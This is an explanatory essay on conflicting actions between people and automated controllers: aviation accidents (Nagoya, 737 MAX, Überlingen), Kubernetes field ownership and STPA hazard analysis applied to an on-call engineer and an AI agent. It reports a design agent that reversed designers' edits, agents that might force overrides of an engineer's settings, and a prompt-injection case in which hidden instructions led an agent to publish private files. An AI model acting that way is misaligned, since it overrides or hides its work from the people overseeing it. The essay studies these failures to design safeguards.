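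Williams says an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script would have made Puppet's restart harmless. He also recommends having a colleague review the checklist for such a move. Reddit's next autoscaler was designed not to act on too many servers at once. That limit would have reduced the damage but would not have kept the autoscaler off. Like the exit command, changing Puppet's declared configuration to "autoscaler stopped" should have kept it off, and would also have removed the conflict between that configuration and what the engineers intended.

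Neither program was an AI agent, but the same thing could happen when an engineer stops one during an outage. Companies often run software that restarts any program that stops unexpectedly. An engineer who kills an agent's processes, as Yue did with her email agent, should check that nothing will restart them.

### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. For most of the last minute and a half, the crew were trying to descend while the autopilot was set to climb.

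The A300 has two controls on its tail that raise or lower the nose. The pilot's wheel moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot can also tilt the whole tailplane (the horizontal stabiliser) to hold the aircraft on its programmed path. The movements and times below come from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), with the times converted to local time.

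| Time (p.m.) | Crew | Automation | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:14:05 | The first officer triggers the "go lever" by accident | Go-around mode starts and thrust rises | Levels off, too high for the landing |
| 8:14:18 | The crew engage both autopilots while the first officer pushes the nose down | The stabiliser moves nose-up for 18 seconds, almost to its limit | Descends towards the runway |
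| 8:15:02 | The captain takes over, with the elevators close to their nose-down limit | The stabiliser stays where it is | Passes about 510 feet |
| 8:15:11 | The captain gives up the landing | Thrust rises sharply | Climbs steeply |
| 8:15:31 | The crew cannot recover | The stabiliser is partway back | Dives from about 1,730 feet |

The targets conflicted because go-around mode is for abandoning a landing and climbing away, while the crew were trying to land. Mode confusion prolonged the conflict, although the captain had twice told the first officer that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The captain did not say that pushing the wheel would make the autopilot tilt the stabiliser further the other way, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that neither pilot sufficiently understood this.

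For about forty seconds the two controls nearly balanced. The crew brought the aircraft back close to the correct path, so the only clear signs of trouble were the force on the wheel and the position of the stabiliser. Meanwhile, the crew were using up the elevators' range to counter the autopilot. When the thrust rose, which also pushes the nose up, they had almost no range left to counter it.

Opposing actions on a web service could go unnoticed in the same way. A steady count of 12 servers may mean that nobody is changing anything, or that the engineer keeps adding servers and the agent keeps removing them. A graph of each party's changes would show which is happening.

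The NTSB (1994) explained in a letter why the crew got so little warning. When pilots trimmed the A300 by hand, they heard a sound as the stabiliser moved, but when the autopilot trimmed it, the cockpit was essentially silent. There was no warning light either. Pushing the wheel with about 33 pounds of force disconnected the autopilot above 1,500 feet, but not below that height in go-around mode. Boeing and Douglas aircraft had disconnects that worked at any height. The NTSB wrote that the accident would probably not have happened if the push had disconnected the autopilot or if an alert had told the crew that the stabiliser was moving.

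Airbus already had a partial remedy. In 1991, an A310 approaching Moscow pitched up severely three times after its crew unknowingly resisted the autopilot, though they regained control. In June 1993, Airbus offered a software change that let pilots disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet by pushing on the wheel. The China Airlines crew began resisting the autopilot at about 1,040 feet, so the change should have helped them, but Airbus had only recommended it and the airline had not installed it.

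The autopilot's design was only part of the cause. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission lists 12 contributing factors, including poor coordination between the pilots and an automatic stall protection that increased the thrust at the worst moment. But the first officer pushed against the autopilot on the captain's instructions, even though the Airbus manual told pilots not to do so in this mode. People who think a machine is doing the wrong thing will often push against it before looking for the off switch, so it makes sense for the push itself to disconnect the machine.

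### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots and the automation moved the same control in turn. Software called MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose when a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS used only one such sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 189 people on the first and all 157 on the second.

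Pilots could stop MCAS and reverse its effect with a thumb switch that trimmed the nose up. But using the switch also reset MCAS, according to a finding of the Indonesian investigation that AirInsight reproduces. About five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could lower the nose again if the sensor reading was still high.

SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the official report on the Ethiopian flight and gives the stabiliser's position after most of these exchanges. Lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

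| Event | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|
| First automatic trim | From 4.6 to 2.1 |
| Captain trims up briefly, then second automatic trim | Down to 0.4 |
| Captain trims up again, with the first officer's help requested | Up to 2.3 |
| Third automatic trim, with the trim motor switched off | No movement |
| About two and a half minutes of pulling on the controls | From 2.3 to 2.1 |
| Two very short upward trims by the pilots | Up to 2.3 |
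| Fourth automatic trim | Down to 1.0 |

The pilots never got the stabiliser back to more than half of its original setting. Switching off the trim motor stopped MCAS but also disabled the thumb switches, and at that speed the hand-turned wheel would have needed too much force. The motor was evidently on again by the end, because both the thumb switches and MCAS moved the stabiliser.

This case resembled a mistaken repair. The pilots and MCAS were both meant to keep the aircraft flying safely, and MCAS treated each correction by the pilots as the return of a dangerous condition. But the false sensor reading came first, so MCAS would have lowered the nose even if the pilots had done nothing. A second sensor might have helped, but information about the pilots' intentions would not have.

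On the Lion Air flight, the captain restored the trim after each of 21 MCAS activations, according to Barshi, Degani and colleagues in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. He then asked the first officer to fly but didn't mention the corrections, which were the only thing keeping the aircraft in the air. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived.

Barshi and colleagues also note that pulling back on the control column stopped the autopilot from trimming the nose down but did not stop MCAS. A pilot who didn't know which system was moving the stabiliser couldn't predict whether pulling back would stop it. AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* reports that the crew that flew the same Lion Air aircraft the day before had met the same fault and switched off the stabiliser trim. They landed safely, but the next crew didn't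 learn of it.

Investigators disagree about how much responsibility the Ethiopian pilots bear. The Ethiopian report gives MCAS as the probable cause. The American and French investigators say the crew also contributed by using too little electric trim and leaving the thrust too high. The French add that the crew had made mistakes before MCAS first activated. The Americans think the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

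Both views may be right, since an aircraft can be recoverable and still demand too much of its crew. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing had assumed pilots would deal correctly with an MCAS malfunction within three seconds. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews did not react as Boeing and the regulator had assumed, and noted that they faced several alarms at once. The assumption is even weaker when MCAS activates repeatedly, because a pilot with a 95% chance of fully correcting each activation would have about a 34% chance of correcting 21 in a row. One incomplete correction wouldn't be fatal, but the shortfalls can add up.

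An AI agent that retries a change whenever an engineer reverses it would put the engineer in much the same position. As a simple safeguard, the agent could respond to the first reversal by reporting that it still sees a problem and leaving the setting alone until the engineer answers. This would sometimes leave a person's mistake in place, but the engineer would not have to reverse the same change 21 times.

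### An agent that reverted designers' edits

The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from graphic design. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent the researchers built to work on the same canvas as its user in Figma, a program for designing websites and apps. The agent responded to each spoken request in up to ten cycles. In each cycle it chose from 38 operations, such as creating a rectangle, then compared the canvas before and after to judge whether it had completed its plan.

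Ten professional designers used the agent for a 15-minute task and a 25-minute task, then gave interviews. Watching the agent build a page step by step made most of them want to join in. Eight said seeing the work made them more aware of how they wanted it done.

But the agent's comparison did not separate the designer's edits from its own. It sometimes misinterpreted an edit or reversed it, apparently in a mistaken attempt at repair. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent worked and saved their ideas for the interview. Six of the ten also said earlier experience with other agents had made them reluctant to interrupt.

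Son and colleagues don't report how many edits the agent reversed or how many designers this affected, so the study shows that the problem occurs but not how often. The agent ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models are more capable. A stronger model might work out which edits were its own by checking its list of past actions, but it would do better if the software identified them.

Perhaps the more important finding is that the designers gave up, whereas Hochstein expects people to end up fighting agents during outages. The designers had little at stake, and an engineer with a failing service would presumably persist longer. But if engineers did withdraw, the logs would show an agent working without correction and no sign of conflict.

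For the second study, the researchers built a new agent, Cleo, which kept separate records of what it and the user had done. Cleo changed its plan only when the user's edits conflicted with the plan or suggested a new direction. Users could also stop it or give it further instructions at any time. Twelve designers, each with at least two years' experience, used Cleo for two tasks, one of 30 minutes and one of 40. In a second session, the designers watched recordings of their work and explained what they had been doing.

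The researchers divided the sessions into 255 turns, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request. They then classified what the designer did during each turn. One turn could fall into several categories.

| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched | 70.20% |
| Left the agent to it and did something else | 69.41% |
| Worked concurrently with the agent's output | 33.73% |
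| Gave new instructions | 26.67% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.06% |

Designers worked at the same time as the agent in 86 of the 255 turns. Some edited the element the agent was working on, some finished a task it had not yet reached, and some changed one item to show what they wanted done to the rest. But these turns also include cases where designers copied the agent's unfinished work to use elsewhere, which can't conflict with the agent's version. So the designer and agent could probably have cancelled each other's work in less than a third of the turns.

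The two studies can't establish that tracking the user's edits made people willing to intervene again. They involved different people and somewhat different tasks, the first study reported no comparable percentage, and Cleo had other new features, including the stop button. Son and colleagues also don't report how often Cleo reversed an edit. They acknowledge that 12 people over two days is a small sample, and that they tested only one agent design and did not vary its speed or ability. An experiment that gave two groups the same agent, but switched tracking on for only one, would be much more informative.

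Tracking who did what should be easier on a web service than on a canvas, because a gateway can record the sender of each command. The reason for a command is harder to record, so an agent that knows the engineer removed server 4 still has to decide whether that was a repair, a test or a mistake.

### Field ownership

Kubernetes has a partial defence against cancelling actions, called server-side apply. According to the official documentation, *Server-Side Apply*, Kubernetes records an owner, or "manager", for each setting. If another party applies a file with a different value for that setting, Kubernetes rejects the change and returns a conflict error. In LearnKube's example, the tool Helm tries to change the number of copies from three to five, and the error message names the setting and its owner, kubectl, the standard command-line tool.

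The party that gets the error can force the change and become the owner, remove the setting from its file and leave it to the current owner, or adopt the current value and become a joint owner. Ownership lasts until somebody changes it, whereas a lease would have held the setting for only a few minutes.

This catches the silent reversal in the earlier example, as long as both parties use server-side apply. If the engineer had applied a file specifying 15 servers and the agent later applied one specifying 10, the agent would have received an error instead of undoing the engineer's work. The error doesn't show whether the cause is a conflict of targets or a mistaken repair, but it prompts somebody to find out before the damage is done.

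Ownership also has to pass safely from one party to another. Suppose a person owns the number of copies and wants automatic scaling to take over. If they delete the number from their file before the scaling software has set one, the setting has no owner and Kubernetes resets it to the default of one copy. The documentation's simplest advice is to keep the number in the file until a conflict error shows that the scaling software has claimed it. Similarly, a pilot handing over control keeps flying until the other pilot takes the controls.

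The largest gap in this protection is that only "apply" requests can fail this way. An ordinary update changes the setting no matter who owns it, and LearnKube shows one raising the number from three to five without an error. Many tools still send ordinary updates. Server-side apply has been generally available in Kubernetes since 2021, but kubectl's apply command still uses the older method unless the user asks for the new one. Helm did not adopt it for new installations until version 4, in November 2025.

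Software can also override a person's change by forcing its own. Kubernetes advises that controllers, the programs that keep its settings at their declared values, always force changes to the objects they own and manage, because they may have no way to resolve a conflict. Strimzi (2026), a project that runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, has its software try without force first. If there is a conflict, the software logs the error and then overwrites the other party's change. A person who had changed one of those settings would still lose the change, but could find out why.

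People can also force more changes than they intend. According to a Kubernetes (2022) post, kubectl can only reject all the conflicting changes in a file or force all of them, although the underlying interface allows a choice for each setting. An engineer who forces a file through to correct one number could overwrite four other settings without looking at them.

An AI agent may be especially likely to force a change through. The error message that LearnKube reproduces lists the forcing option first, and an agent trying to finish its task could choose that option. The agent's gateway could reject forced changes, so that conflicts with an engineer always went to a person.

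The system also identifies owners by name, and kubectl uses the name "kubectl" by default. An engineer and an agent who both keep that default would presumably count as one owner, so neither would get an error when overwriting the other's changes. This is another reason to give agents separate identities, as AWS has begun to do.

Even perfect ownership records would not show that changes to different settings oppose each other. If the engineer doubles the number of servers while the agent halves the memory of each one, Kubernetes reports no conflict, though the service may be no better off. At Nagoya, the pilots moved the elevators and the autopilot moved the stabiliser, so a rule of one owner per control would have allowed both actions. Detecting such a conflict requires knowing how both controls affect the aircraft.

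## Finding unsafe combinations of actions in advance

If the engineer restarts the standby database just as the agent moves the service's traffic onto it, the service has no working database, even though each command may be sensible by itself. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous actions before anyone builds or runs a system, and an extension of it covers dangerous combinations like this one.

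### The four steps of STPA

STPA is based on the observation that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as intended. Leveson and Thomas, who developed the method, give an example from Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the device disabled the cars, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

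In the first step, analysts choose the losses they want to prevent and identify the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. For the web service, the loss might be that customers can't place orders, and the hazard might be that no working database is answering requests. In the second step, analysts draw the control loops, with each controller's actions and feedback.

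In the third step, they consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table shows these for a failover ordered by the agent.

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take the action | The main database fails and the agent leaves the traffic there |
| The controller takes the action | The agent moves traffic to a standby that lacks recent orders |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent moves traffic before the standby has finished restarting |
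| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent stops after switching six of the ten servers |

Leveson and Thomas say these four categories cover every possibility. Analysts turn each entry into a rule, such as "the agent must not move traffic to a standby that lacks recent orders". They do this even where a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail.

The fourth step is to work out why a controller would act unsafely. In an example from Kopeikin and colleagues, a person supervising a fleet of drones approves an outdated plan because the fleet's software revises the plan so often that the person never finishes reviewing it. An agent that kept revising its repair plan could cause the same problem for an on-call engineer.

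Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause the others found and many more, at lower cost. They are not neutral about their own method, but it is plausible that STPA finds more causes, because older methods mostly look for broken components and nothing broke on the ferries.

### Two correct checks

Ordinary STPA would produce two sensible rules for the standby database. The engineer must not restart it while it is carrying traffic, and the agent must not move traffic to it unless it is running.

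At 2:15:00 the engineer correctly finds that the standby is carrying no traffic, and the agent correctly finds that it is running. At 2:15:05 the engineer sends the restart and the agent starts the failover. The service then has no working database until the restart finishes, although each party tried to follow its own rule.

Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers working in parallel may each leave a job to the other, or make wrong assumptions about what the other is doing. In the fourth step, they tell analysts to consider conflicting commands and false beliefs about other controllers. A careful analyst could therefore find the clash at 2:15. But the table in the third step has entries only for individual actions by each controller, so the analyst has to think of the pair unprompted.

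### An extension for teams

Kopeikin and colleagues extended STPA to cover controllers that work as a team. They first describe the relationships between the controllers along seven dimensions. The last column applies these dimensions to the 2 a.m. outage.

| Dimension | Options | The 2 a.m. outage |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controller | Humans, machines or both | Both |
| Hierarchy | Supervisory, peer or mixed | Peer |
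| Intent | Cooperative, adversarial or mixed | Cooperative |
| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected | Disconnected until the engineer reaches a computer |
| Information exchange | Messages, observation, or prediction alone | Mostly observation |
| Roles | Prescribed, dynamic or ad hoc | Ad hoc |
| Origins | Designed together, or meeting in the field | Meeting in the field |

Before the next outage, the company could prescribe roles, have the agent send a message before each change, and let engineers rehearse with the agent.

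Kopeikin and colleagues also define nine patterns of interaction, which they call "dynamics". Three of these concern authority. In shared authority, more than one controller may take the same action. For example, either the engineer or the agent may order a failover. In a transfer of authority, the right to take an action passes from one controller to another. In dynamic authority, a controller's rights change with the situation, whether or not anyone else gains them. For example, a company might let its agent restart databases at night but not during the day.

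Two of the other dynamics are about communication. Cognitive alignment means keeping the controllers' beliefs consistent, and lateral coordination means that peers arrange their actions directly with each other. In mutually closing control loops, one controller acts and another supplies the feedback, as when the agent orders a failover and the engineer confirms that payments are going through. The last three cover changes in who supervises whom (dynamic hierarchy), who belongs to the team (dynamic membership) and who can reach whom (dynamic connectivity).

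The researchers tried out these categories by classifying their 101 aerospace interactions by dimension and dynamic. The systems included formation flying, drone light shows, and airliners with one pilot and a helper on the ground. In one case, the collision-avoidance units on two aircraft coordinate directly with each other while each crew flies its own aircraft. The survey shows that the categories fit real designs, but it does not show how common each dynamic is.

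### Sixteen combinations

An unsafe combination is a set of control actions by two or more controllers that is hazardous even if each action is harmless alone. To find such combinations, Kopeikin and colleagues list every way the team could act or fail to act, then every order in which the actions could start and end.

In the database example, the main database, A, is failing, and the standby, B, is healthy and up to date. The engineer and the agent can each move traffic to the standby, restart the standby, do both or do neither, which makes 16 combinations. Suppose that the restart command targets B by name and takes two minutes, while the failover command simply swaps the two databases' roles.

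| | Agent does neither | Agent restarts B | Agent moves traffic | Agent does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer does neither** | Outage continues | Outage continues | Safe | Depends on order |
| **Engineer restarts B** | Outage continues | Outage continues | Depends on order | Depends on order |
| **Engineer moves traffic** | Safe | Depends on order | Traffic returns to A | Traffic returns to A |
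| **Engineer does both** | Depends on order | Depends on order | Traffic returns to A | Traffic returns to A |

Only two of the 16 combinations are safe in any order. Eight are hazardous in any order. In four of these, nobody moves the traffic, and in the other four, both parties do, so the second swap sends it back to the failing database. The remaining six are safe or hazardous depending on the order. In these, the traffic moves once and somebody also restarts B, perhaps to clear old connections before B takes over.

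For those six, the analyst has to compare when the move and the restart begin and end. Either action can come first, which gives eight cases.

| Earlier event | Later event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move starts | Restart starts | Hazardous |
| Move starts | Restart ends | Hazardous |
| Move ends | Restart starts | Hazardous |
| Move ends | Restart ends | Hazardous |
| Restart starts | Move starts | Safe only if the restart has already ended |
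| Restart starts | Move ends | Safe only if the restart ended before the move started |
| Restart ends | Move starts | Safe |
| Restart ends | Move ends | Safe only if the restart ended before the move started |

In all eight hazardous cases, the move starts before the restart ends. One rule about order can therefore cover them all, and the whole example needs only three design rules.

1. One named party must order the failover, with a named substitute who takes over after, say, three minutes.
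2. The failover command must be idempotent, as in "make B the main database".
3. The gateway that carries both parties' commands must reject a failover while B is restarting, and reject a restart of B once a failover to it has started.

The gateway has to enforce the third rule because the parties' own checks can go out of date within seconds, as they did at 2:15. Giving the parties separate leases on A and B wouldn't help, because the failover depends on both databases. The rule also needs an exception so that somebody can restart B if it hangs, say, an hour after taking over. The gateway could allow the restart after a person confirms that B is carrying traffic.

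The 16 results hold only in the situation described. If B lacked recent orders, moving traffic to it would lose data, and the two safe combinations would become hazardous. If A were healthy, doing nothing would be safe. An analyst therefore has to repeat the exercise for each state of the service that matters.

The number of combinations also grows quickly, and two parties with ten possible actions each have more than a million. Kopeikin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that groups combinations and automates part of the search. In the database example, counting only how many parties take each action reduces the 16 combinations to nine. This grouping loses some details, such as whether one party took both actions, but an analyst can restore them for the groups that look dangerous.

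The researchers use the nine dynamics as prompts to explain how an unsafe combination could come about. An analyst considering lateral coordination might realise that the agent could announce the failover in a ticket comment that the engineer hasn't read. When considering dynamic membership, the analyst might imagine a second engineer joining and restarting B without knowing about the agent. The gateway would block the clash in both cases.

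### What the method has found

Kopeikin calls the extended method STPA-Teaming and tried it on a design for crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together. The analysis revealed causes of unsafe behaviour that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the method's inventor did the analysis, and a second look at any system may turn up something new. A fairer test would have two groups of analysts study the same system, one with the extension and one without.

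Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* applies STPA-Teaming to aircraft that exchange data by laser. The aircraft must coordinate closely to keep their beams pointed at each other in flight. The analysis found that poor coordination, as well as broken parts, could cause them to lose the link.

*STPA-Coordination* is a separate extension motivated by similar concerns. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applied it to a Norwegian military programme that certifies people to operate groups of drones. Observers of the training had already seen unclear roles, poor communication and mismatched intentions between operators and drones. The analysis turned these problems into design constraints and training exercises. Because it started from real behaviour in a simulator, it is less speculative than an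 analysis of a design on paper.

STPA can also help with a single controller's mistaken beliefs. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to look for feedback that would mislead an operator about the automation's mode, using the Boeing 777 autopilot as an example.

In the earlier case, an engineer expected a proposal and got a failover. The unsafe action was giving the instruction to an agent in act-alone mode, and its cause was the engineer's false belief about the mode. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep the action separate from its cause, because the instruction is dangerous whatever the engineer believes. Once the action is listed, the analyst can look for ways to correct the belief. Model checking can search far more sequences of events than STPA, but STPA can start from a rough sketch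 of the system and can include causes such as poor training.

### STPA on AI systems

Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to AI. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied it to a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an insulin controller that learns each patient's doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The four steps still worked but needed adapting, because AI models can be opaque, their abilities uncertain and their outputs complex. The first step was also less straightforward than in aviation, where everyone agrees that a crash is a loss, because people disagree about what counts as harm from an image generator.

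*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses the closest case to an on-call team, a coding agent inside an imagined AI company. The controllers are an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, and the controlled process is the company's code. In one unsafe action, the oversight team has the authority to stop the agent but does so only after the agent has done harm, possibly because the decision procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue.

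Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and used AI models to suggest some of the scenarios. They say other analysts could reasonably reach different results, and nobody has checked their findings against a company's operating data. Their list is therefore best used as things for a real company to check.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps people carry out STPA, and applies STPA to the tool itself. The analysis includes the tool's on-call engineer as one of the controllers. The hazards include emailing a report that still contains unresolved errors. Like the work by Carlucci and colleagues, the analysis considers unsafe actions one controller at a time.

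Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) say in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that their framework doesn't yet fully cover systems with several AI agents or with people and AI as joint controllers. Nobody seems to have applied STPA-Teaming to an engineer and an AI agent repairing the same service, although the database example suggests that starting would be fairly simple.

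### Whether an agent's actions can be listed

The main objection to using STPA here is that it needs a list of control actions. An autopilot has a fixed set, but an AI agent with access to a command line can write and run a program that nobody anticipated, so an analyst can't put that program in the grid.

An agent can act only through its tools, and the company can list those tools and their permissions. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work for a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change events and send email. In the paper's example, the agent moves a work meeting that clashes with the user's medical appointment, then reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues.

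Using STPA, Doshi and colleagues derive a requirement that emails to attendees contain no private details, and turn it into a rule about which data may reach the email tool. A second rule requires the agent to email every attendee once after each change. In their design, software outside the agent blocks some sequences of tool calls, requires others, allows others freely, and asks the user about the rest. An exhaustive search of a small model of the system found leaks only when the rules were absent. They had not yet built the software or tried it with a real agent.

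These rules work without anyone predicting what the agent will decide. The gateway in the database example likewise rejects a failover during a restart, whatever the agent's reason for ordering it. The reply is therefore a good one for an agent with a few narrow tools.

Finding unsafe combinations in advance works less well when the danger lies in what the agent passes to a tool. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes software that enforces the order and number of an agent's actions. It can stop two agents from holding the same lock, or one agent from using an approval twice, but it doesn't stop a permitted call that contains a secret. A rule that lets the agent change a database's settings doesn't distinguish safe values from unsafe ones. A tool that runs any command is the extreme case, because it is a single entry on the list of actions but can do almost anything.

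Tools that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which hidden instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. They note that people can easily add tools, so a list may soon be out of date. They also limit their approach to agents with a specific task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for a general-purpose agent. An on-call agent falls between the two, since it has one job but outages vary widely.

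A tool labeled read-only can also be part of an unsafe combination. In some database systems, a long query on a standby delays the copying of new data to it. If the agent runs such a query while investigating and the engineer then starts a failover to that standby, customers may lose their latest orders. An analyst who considered only tools that make changes would miss this combination.

A better starting point is to list the conditions that each important action relies on, then ask what could change them. For example, a failover relies on the standby being up and holding recent data. The analyst can look for anything the agent might do that affects either condition, including reading data. The same approach works for the engineer, since nobody can list all of the engineer's possible commands either. STPA already treats people this way, since an analyst writes "the crew brake too late" without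 listing the crew's physical movements.

This still depends on somebody knowing that a long query can delay copying. A company could reduce the number of unknown effects by replacing the agent's command line during incidents with a few tools that engineers understand well. The agent would then have to ask the engineer for anything else, which would slow some repairs.

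## Who should prevail when the person and the agent disagree

The gateway in the database example rejects a restart of the standby during the few minutes of a failover, even if the engineer insists on it. Aviation regulators and aircraft designers have also decided that a machine should sometimes prevail over a person, although many engineers would object that a human should always have the last word.

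### The argument for human final authority

The argument has four premises.

1. A human is responsible for the outcome.
2. Whoever is responsible should have final authority.
3. The human can intervene in time.
4. The human's judgement at that moment is at least as good as the machine's.

The first two premises are about fairness. By themselves, they show that it would be wrong to blame an engineer whom an agent could overrule. The other two are about results. An engineer who arrives too late, or who acts on worse information than the agent, may do harm by overruling it. Because the argument uses the word "always", all four premises have to hold in every case.

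### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio and recalculates the risk of a collision every second. At cruising height, it gives the crew a spoken order to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory, about 35 seconds before a predicted collision. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The pilots have to carry out the order because TCAS doesn't move the controls.

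| Time (p.m.) | Controller in Zurich | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:34:49 | Tells the Tupolev to descend | Level at 36,000 feet | Level at 36,000 feet |
| 11:34:56 | | TCAS orders a climb as the crew start to descend | TCAS orders a descent, which the captain follows |
| 11:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | Keeps descending | Keeps descending |
| 11:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's report | Keeps descending | Reports a TCAS descent |
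| 11:35:24 | Busy with another aircraft | TCAS orders a faster climb | Keeps descending |
| 11:35:32 | | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain in charge replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.

According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also issued instructions. TCAS would probably have prevented it too if both crews had obeyed it. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

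The controller was working alone at two stations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technical work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision warning on the radar screens. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes ahead but couldn't get through by phone.

The rules on TCAS contradicted each other. One international document allowed pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority", while another required them to avoid manoeuvring against an advisory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited such a manoeuvre, but elsewhere it described the controller's instructions and a visual lookout as the most important protection against a collision. Russian officials told DW that their pilots were expected to consider both the controller's order and the TCAS advisory, then decide.

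*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an earlier warning, a near miss in January 2001 between two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people in total, in almost identical circumstances. Albright thinks Americans were unfair to blame the Russian pilots, because American rules clearly put TCAS first but the international rules did not.

The BFU concluded that pilots should not have a choice about following TCAS advisories. It accepted that in principle the pilot should have the final decision, but said a pilot has no better basis for that decision than TCAS provides. It also argued that TCAS makes sense only if every crew relies on it. This second argument applies even to a pilot with excellent judgement, because the safe direction depends on what the other crew does, and the other crew is following its own advisory.

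### The rule on advisories today

The current European rule, which Britain has kept, decides in advance who prevails. *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, in the handbook of the British regulator, the CAA, requires pilots to follow a collision-avoidance advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

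According to FlightGlobal, pilots should trust TCAS over the controller because the controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate. At Überlingen, the radar picture updated only every 12 seconds. Pilots should follow an advisory even when they can see another aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one.

Conflicting orders have also caused trouble in aviation. The journalist David Learmount describes a case where a controller told a Boeing 767 to climb immediately, just before the collision-avoidance system issued an order to descend. The crew of an Airbus A319 were following their own order to climb, and the two aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically. Even a clear rule can be weakened when written into a manual. *SIB 2013-11R1*, a European Union Aviation Safety Agency bulletin, warns that some crews may read their manuals as permission to disregard a collision-avoidance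 advisory because of what they can see.

The machine's priority is also limited. A working paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, puts warnings about stalling, wind shear and the ground ahead of collision advisories. The pilot still moves the controls and can refuse an order that would endanger the aircraft. Some aircraft can fly the manoeuvre automatically, which avoids overreactions and turns in the wrong direction. But in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)*, the pilots' federation IFALPA wants pilots to keep the option of flying it by hand.

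### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Some fighter aircraft go further and take the controls from the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The pilot doesn't have to do anything and may be unconscious. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who blacked out under high acceleration in an F-16 and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up.

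Pilots insisted on having final authority, so the engineers testing an early version of the system let them override it at any time. According to an account held by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, the engineers changed their minds because a push in the wrong direction lasting only 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height during a steep recovery. They then stopped the pilot from rolling or turning the aircraft during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, within limits, and could switch the system off with a paddle at the base of the control stick.

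The pilot kept final authority but had to exercise it deliberately. This design distinguishes a considered decision to take over from a reflex, and a disoriented pilot's input would probably be a reflex.

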